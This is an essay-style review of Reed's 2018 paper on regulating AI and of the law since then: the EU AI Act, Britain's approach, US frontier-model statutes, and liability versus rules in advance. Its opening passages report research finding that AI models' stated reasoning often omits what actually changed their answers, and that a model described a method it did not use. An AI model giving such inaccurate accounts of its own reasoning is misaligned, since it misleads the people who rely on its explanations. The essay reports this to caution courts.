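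Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The percentages may not hold for newer models, but the experiment shows that a convincing explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

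In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a similar mismatch. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the answer and separately worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

A court should therefore give little weight to a model's own account of why it refused a loan. Chen and colleagues found the effect of the hints by changing the input and rerunning the model, which is close to the method Reed recommended for investigating decisions after the event. His approach works better here than any rule that accepts a plausible written reason.

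### Reed's later work on explanations

In a 2021 paper, Reed and the doctoral researchers Keri Grieman and Joseph Early asked what sort of explanation courts and regulators should expect. Lawyers are used to explanations that tell a story. A doctor who gets a diagnosis wrong, for example, can say what she noticed, what she ignored and what she was thinking. Reed and his colleagues call a similar story about a machine an "Asimov explanation", after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots behave for reasons that people can follow. They argue that current AI cannot provide such stories, and that demanding them before an AI system is used would often amount to banning it.

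Reed and colleagues compare two explanations of an accident, loosely based on the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In their version, the car's software first gives a 0.82 probability that the object in the road is a plastic bag, so the car does not slow down. After more sensor data arrives, the software gives a 0.91 probability that the object is a person, and the car brakes too late. In the second explanation, a human driver says that the pedestrian's dark coat was flapping and looked like a rubbish bag. The driver's story sounds more certain, but it depends on memory, and a court would still have to decide whether it was more likely than not to be true. They conclude that the law should accept probabilistic explanations from machines, since it already relies on uncertain explanations from people.

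This is persuasive for the car they describe, which has separate parts for identifying objects and deciding whether to brake. Their explanation would be much harder to produce for a car in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because the network might have no step at which it labels the pedestrian a bag.

The paper also partly solves the problem with Reed's 2018 rule. Before allowing automated cars on the road, a regulator could compare their accident rates with those of human drivers, investigate failures in training as if they were real crashes, and check how the developer plans to monitor the cars. These checks would not explain exactly how a car will decide, but they could reassure the public without banning neural networks. The pneumonia study is a reason not to rely on accident rates alone. Reed and colleagues agree that such figures can mislead,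 since a car might have fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones. Grieman and Early (2023) later developed a framework that combines categories of risk with tools for explaining AI.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of duty. Article 13, which applies before use, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks. This is much less than the Lords wanted, because a maker can comply without fully explaining every decision the system will take. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), which analysed a draft of the Act, observes that in regulation, transparency is a means of protecting wider values, while researchers who build explanation tools tend to treat it as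 an end in itself.

Article 86 applies after a decision. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Someone who believes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for an explanation. The organisation must describe the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it avoids a limit that the Lords criticised in Britain's data protection bill in 2018. The bill's safeguards covered only fully automated decisions, and the researcher Michael Veale had told the Lords that few highly significant decisions were fully automated.

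If the woman who was refused a loan had applied in the EU, Article 86 would probably entitle her to learn that a program had scored her and that her income and missed payment had counted against her. It does not expressly entitle her to know that £2,000 more would have been enough, though she might get that from data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but that telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

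## How has the paper been received, and has later law followed its advice?

Lawmakers since 2018 have sometimes done what Reed advised, though there is no evidence that his article influenced them. Britain came closest by leaving AI to existing regulators. The EU passed the kind of general law he opposed. Three American states have passed laws that regulate the companies that make the most powerful models, regardless of how people use those models.

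### Early readers

Olhede and Wolfe, who introduced the issue in which Reed's article appeared, read him as arguing that small changes to the law are less risky than quickly writing a new legal code. They presented liability as his first choice for regulating automated decisions, and thought he had asked "fascinating questions" about whether pre-emptive legislation works. They summarized him fairly but said little about his exceptions for fundamental rights and public safety.

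Olhede and Wolfe were less confident that a court could decide who was liable. They compare an algorithm to a recipe and data to the ingredients, since either can spoil the dish and different companies may have supplied them. A designer might also have to choose between a program with the best average result and one that does slightly worse on average but avoids the worst mistakes, and they ask which choice would be negligent. Suppose one program for sorting emergency patients misses two urgent cases in every thousand, all of them children, and another misses three, spread evenly across all ages. The old cases about ginger beer and auditors offer little guidance on whether a careful designer could choose the first program.

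*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021), another early work, cites Reed's article only in passing. It lists the article with three other works on fundamental rights, profiling and discrimination, topics it leaves for future research, and it cites other people on liability. But the scheme it describes, which Malta had already adopted, has a lot in common with what Reed wanted. Three of the six authors helped run the authority in charge of the scheme, so they were not neutral judges of it.

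In Malta, certification of AI systems is voluntary unless another regulator or law requires it. The financial regulator required the certifying authority's audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app. Ellul and colleagues argue that rules should follow the activity because the same wrong can happen with or without AI. For example, the US Congress's 1974 ban on sex discrimination in lending applied whether a clerk or a computer turned an applicant down.

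A certified system needs a "forensic node", a secure store that records inputs and outputs as they occur. It also needs a technical administrator who can stop the system and, if necessary, restore an earlier version. These requirements address missing logs and deleted models, either of which can make an investigation fail. They have to be in place before anything goes wrong, so even Reed's ex post transparency depends on some regulation in advance.

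The scheme also suggests a compromise between Reed's position and that of Barnett, who wanted a single regulator for all algorithms. One authority employs the scarce AI specialists, and the regulators of medicine or finance decide when to use them.

Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, drew a lesson from the internet that counts against Reed's advice to regulate in small steps. Murray had recently written a book with Reed, and the article discusses Reed's earlier work on the legitimacy of internet law. Black and Murray argue that Western governments passed separate laws on issues such as copyright and hate speech but missed a larger change, as a few companies took control of online communication. By about 2010, platforms such as Facebook were setting most of the rules themselves. Black and Murray feared that the same would happen with AI if governments dealt with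 bias, liability and copyright one at a time.

They found that governments have usually stepped in early when a technology used a scarce public resource or threatened serious harm. Countries met to regulate radio in 1906, ten years after Marconi demonstrated it, because the airwaves had limited room. The telephone dates from the 1870s, but the United States did not regulate it until 1910. Today the usual reason for early approval is safety, as with medicines and self-driving cars, which fits Reed's exceptions well.

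The internet is an imperfect test of his approach, however, because governments did not leave it to ordinary liability law. Lawmakers gave websites special protection from liability for what their users posted, as Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues explain in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023). Europe did this through the electronic commerce directive, the one early law that Reed considered a real success.

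### Britain's existing regulators

In March 2023, the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed that existing regulators apply five principles within their own fields. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions, and they had no legal force. The white paper did not propose a general AI law or a new AI regulator.

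The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulate to innovate* (2021) had urged ministers to consider giving regulators more powers and a formal way to share expertise and intelligence. The white paper promised some central support and coordination but no new powers, so a regulator could do no more than before about a harmful program just outside its remit.

In February 2024, the government asked regulators to publish their plans for AI and announced £10 million to improve their skills. The Labour government elected that July said it would legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and in late 2026 Britain still relied mainly on its existing regulators.

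But Britain also set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 to test powerful models by agreement with the companies that make them. This partly answers the objection to "masterly inactivity", because officials can learn about the risks before they write any rules. However, companies with something to hide have the least reason to agree to testing.

Existing law also develops only if people use it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) agrees with Reed that the ordinary law of negligence, consumer protection and competition should apply to AI companies, but reports that attempts to apply consumer protection and accountability law to AI remain isolated and limited to a few jurisdictions. Eight years after Reed's article, courts had decided few of the cases that would show whether he was right.

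### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers almost all uses of AI but sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as exploiting people's disabilities to manipulate them and some kinds of social scoring. The next tier is high-risk systems. These are either part of products that already need safety checks, such as machinery, medical devices and toys, or meant for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit and policing. Their makers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. Some other systems bring only transparency duties. Chatbot makers, for example, must ensure people know they are talking to a machine. Most AI brings no new duties of this kind, and that would probably include Reed's diet-planning fridge.

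The Act is the kind of general law that Reed opposed, but its strictest duties mostly concern public safety and fundamental rights, where he also wanted rules in advance. It is also partly sectoral, since the product group builds on existing safety laws. It differs from his advice in how much it requires and how soon.

Glauner (2021), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, thought existing rules made the proposal unnecessary. He warned that it would make using or developing AI in safety-critical fields such as healthcare almost impossible. The warning was credible partly because the draft required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a dataset is free of errors without already having a good idea of the truth. A hospital training a program on old diagnoses,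 for instance, does not know which were wrong. The final Act requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", which makes Glauner's prediction less likely.

It is too early to settle the question from experience because the EU has postponed the main duties. Those for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Amendments made in 2026 moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers Article 13's duty to give users proper instructions, but not the bans or the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which already applied.

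Reed could reasonably take the sixteen-month delay as support for his view of early legislation. The EU wrote the duties before anybody had worked out in detail how to meet them, much as it had with electronic signatures. But the delay is not evidence that the duties are wrong, and in the meantime people applying for jobs and loans go without the protection.

### American state laws on frontier developers

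California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

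New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

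None of these laws is limited to one sector. A company that sells the same model to hospitals, banks and schools has one set of duties, which apply even if no customer has been harmed. Reed did not recommend this. But the California and New York laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and do not set detailed standards for how safe a model must be. Incident reports also help officials learn which risks are real, and Reed wanted to wait for that knowledge.

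The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups SB 53 with the EU's rules for general-purpose models and a South Korean law on "high-impact" AI in critical sectors. It concludes that it is too early to assess in detail whether these requirements change companies' behaviour or reduce harm.

### Prevention or compensation

Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, writes that lawyers first discussed substitution, such as what happens to liability when an automated car replaces a human driver. By 2023, the law was turning to risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm across a whole system before it occurs. Reed's article belongs mainly to the earlier discussion.

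*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) summarises the academic case for regulating AI before it causes harm. The case rests partly on problems Reed had acknowledged, the cost of proving what caused a harm and the difficulty of noticing some harms at all. It also rests on a regulator's power to influence how companies design their systems.

Kretschmer and colleagues, who work in law and economics, do not cite Reed but favour liability even more strongly than he did. They would let governments ban unacceptable systems, but would replace the Act's complex high-risk rules with a simpler duty. Developers and the businesses that deploy their systems would be jointly responsible for quickly correcting unlawful results from any system they keep updating.

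For compensation, they would divide responsibility according to how the system is used and where the problem with the data came from. In their example of a car park that uses a camera to read number plates, the developer should have to update the system if the country changes the design of its plates, but the operator should bear the loss if someone gets in with a fake plate. A chatbot is different because it keeps changing and can learn from its users, so the developer and the company offering it should share liability if people deliberately feed it biased information.

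This makes whoever could best prevent the harm pay for it, but somebody first has to work out what went wrong. A driver locked out of the car park will not know whether the camera failed because of a new design or because somebody tampered with the system. Kretschmer and colleagues would let only developers who had disclosed enough about their inputs escape liability. Like Reed, they would make a developer's legal position depend on what it can explain.

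They also doubt that the human oversight required by the Act will catch many mistakes. Suppose a program makes a dangerous error in one decision in 10,000. An employee who checks 500 decisions at random has about a 95% chance of seeing no errors. Oversight is more useful when mistakes are frequent or follow a recognisable pattern.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, agrees that researchers have concentrated on prevention and neglected what happens after a harm, including who should pay and how victims can get the money, but argues that national liability law works badly for AI that crosses borders. For example, a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on a model that an American company has released for anyone to use. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but it is unclear whether the American company is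 also responsible. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He did not go ahead, but the claim would have raised difficult questions about which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply.

The strongest reason not to rely on liability is that it gives companies too little incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a developer worth £10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing £100 billion of damage, and could remove the risk by spending £500 million. The expected damage is £1 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But the developer can lose only the £10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is £100 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so on financial grounds alone the developer would not take it. Victims would also recover at most a tenth of their losses, and money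 cannot compensate people who have died.

Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount insurers will cover. Tran notes that the state often has to back the insurers for nuclear accidents, and looks to nuclear and vaccine injury schemes for ideas such as shared compensation funds. But some catastrophes would cost more than any single country could pay, and Tran doubts that rival governments will cooperate easily on a fund.

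Liability also works poorly when a harm is spread across many people. If a faulty shopping assistant costs a million people £5 each, hardly anyone will sue, even though the total loss is £5 million. A group claim or a fine can solve that problem. It is harder to see what a court could do about Abiri's main concern, that chatbots may isolate people in echo chambers and weaken public debate, because nobody can show how much worse off they are when their neighbours are badly informed. Abiri argues that risk regulation handles this poorly too, since it concentrates on dangers that officials can measure.

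Despite these objections, liability is still useful in cases such as a broken leg or bad tax advice. But they are reasons to add rules in advance for harms too large or too diffuse for a court to put right. The EU now has both, having passed the AI Act and revised its product liability law.

### General-purpose models

Reed's approach works best when each system has a recognisable use, such as a lender's credit model in finance or a program that reads X-rays in medicine. It suits general-purpose models less well, because a single model can do both jobs and also write a contract or advise a lonely teenager.

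In 2021, Ellul and colleagues asked, but did not settle, whether regulators should control underlying software when it supports many applications and customers decide how to use it.

A sectoral approach can still deal with many of the harms. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to diagnose patients remains responsible for their care, and the medical regulator can tell it what checks to make. But the hospital may not be able to correct the model. Kretschmer and colleagues observe that the last company in the chain may lack the knowledge, technical ability or power to provide a remedy. Suppose a model often confuses two drugs when people write to it in Welsh. A hospital, a pharmacy app and an insurer's helpline might each see a few mistakes and blame their own staff. Only the developer could find the common cause and fix it for everybody.

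Other uses have no obvious regulator. If someone at home asks a general chatbot about chest pains, no hospital is involved and nobody has sold the chatbot as a medical device. If a criminal uses a model to help plan an attack, criminal law covers the attacker, but no sectoral regulator is responsible for making the model harder to misuse.

The EU decided that makers of general-purpose models needed their own duties. An early proposal from the member states would have let a maker avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it had no reason to expect misuse. The final Act instead requires makers to document their models and have a policy on copyright. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a code of practice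 published in 2025 explains how to meet these duties.

General-purpose models therefore weaken Reed's case for relying on sector regulation alone. They weaken his case against a general AI law less, because a legislature can impose duties on a few developers without regulating every program that scores a loan or plans a diet. It still has to decide which developers to include, usually by the amount of calculation used in training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 calculations, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 would therefore face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but fall outside SB 53.
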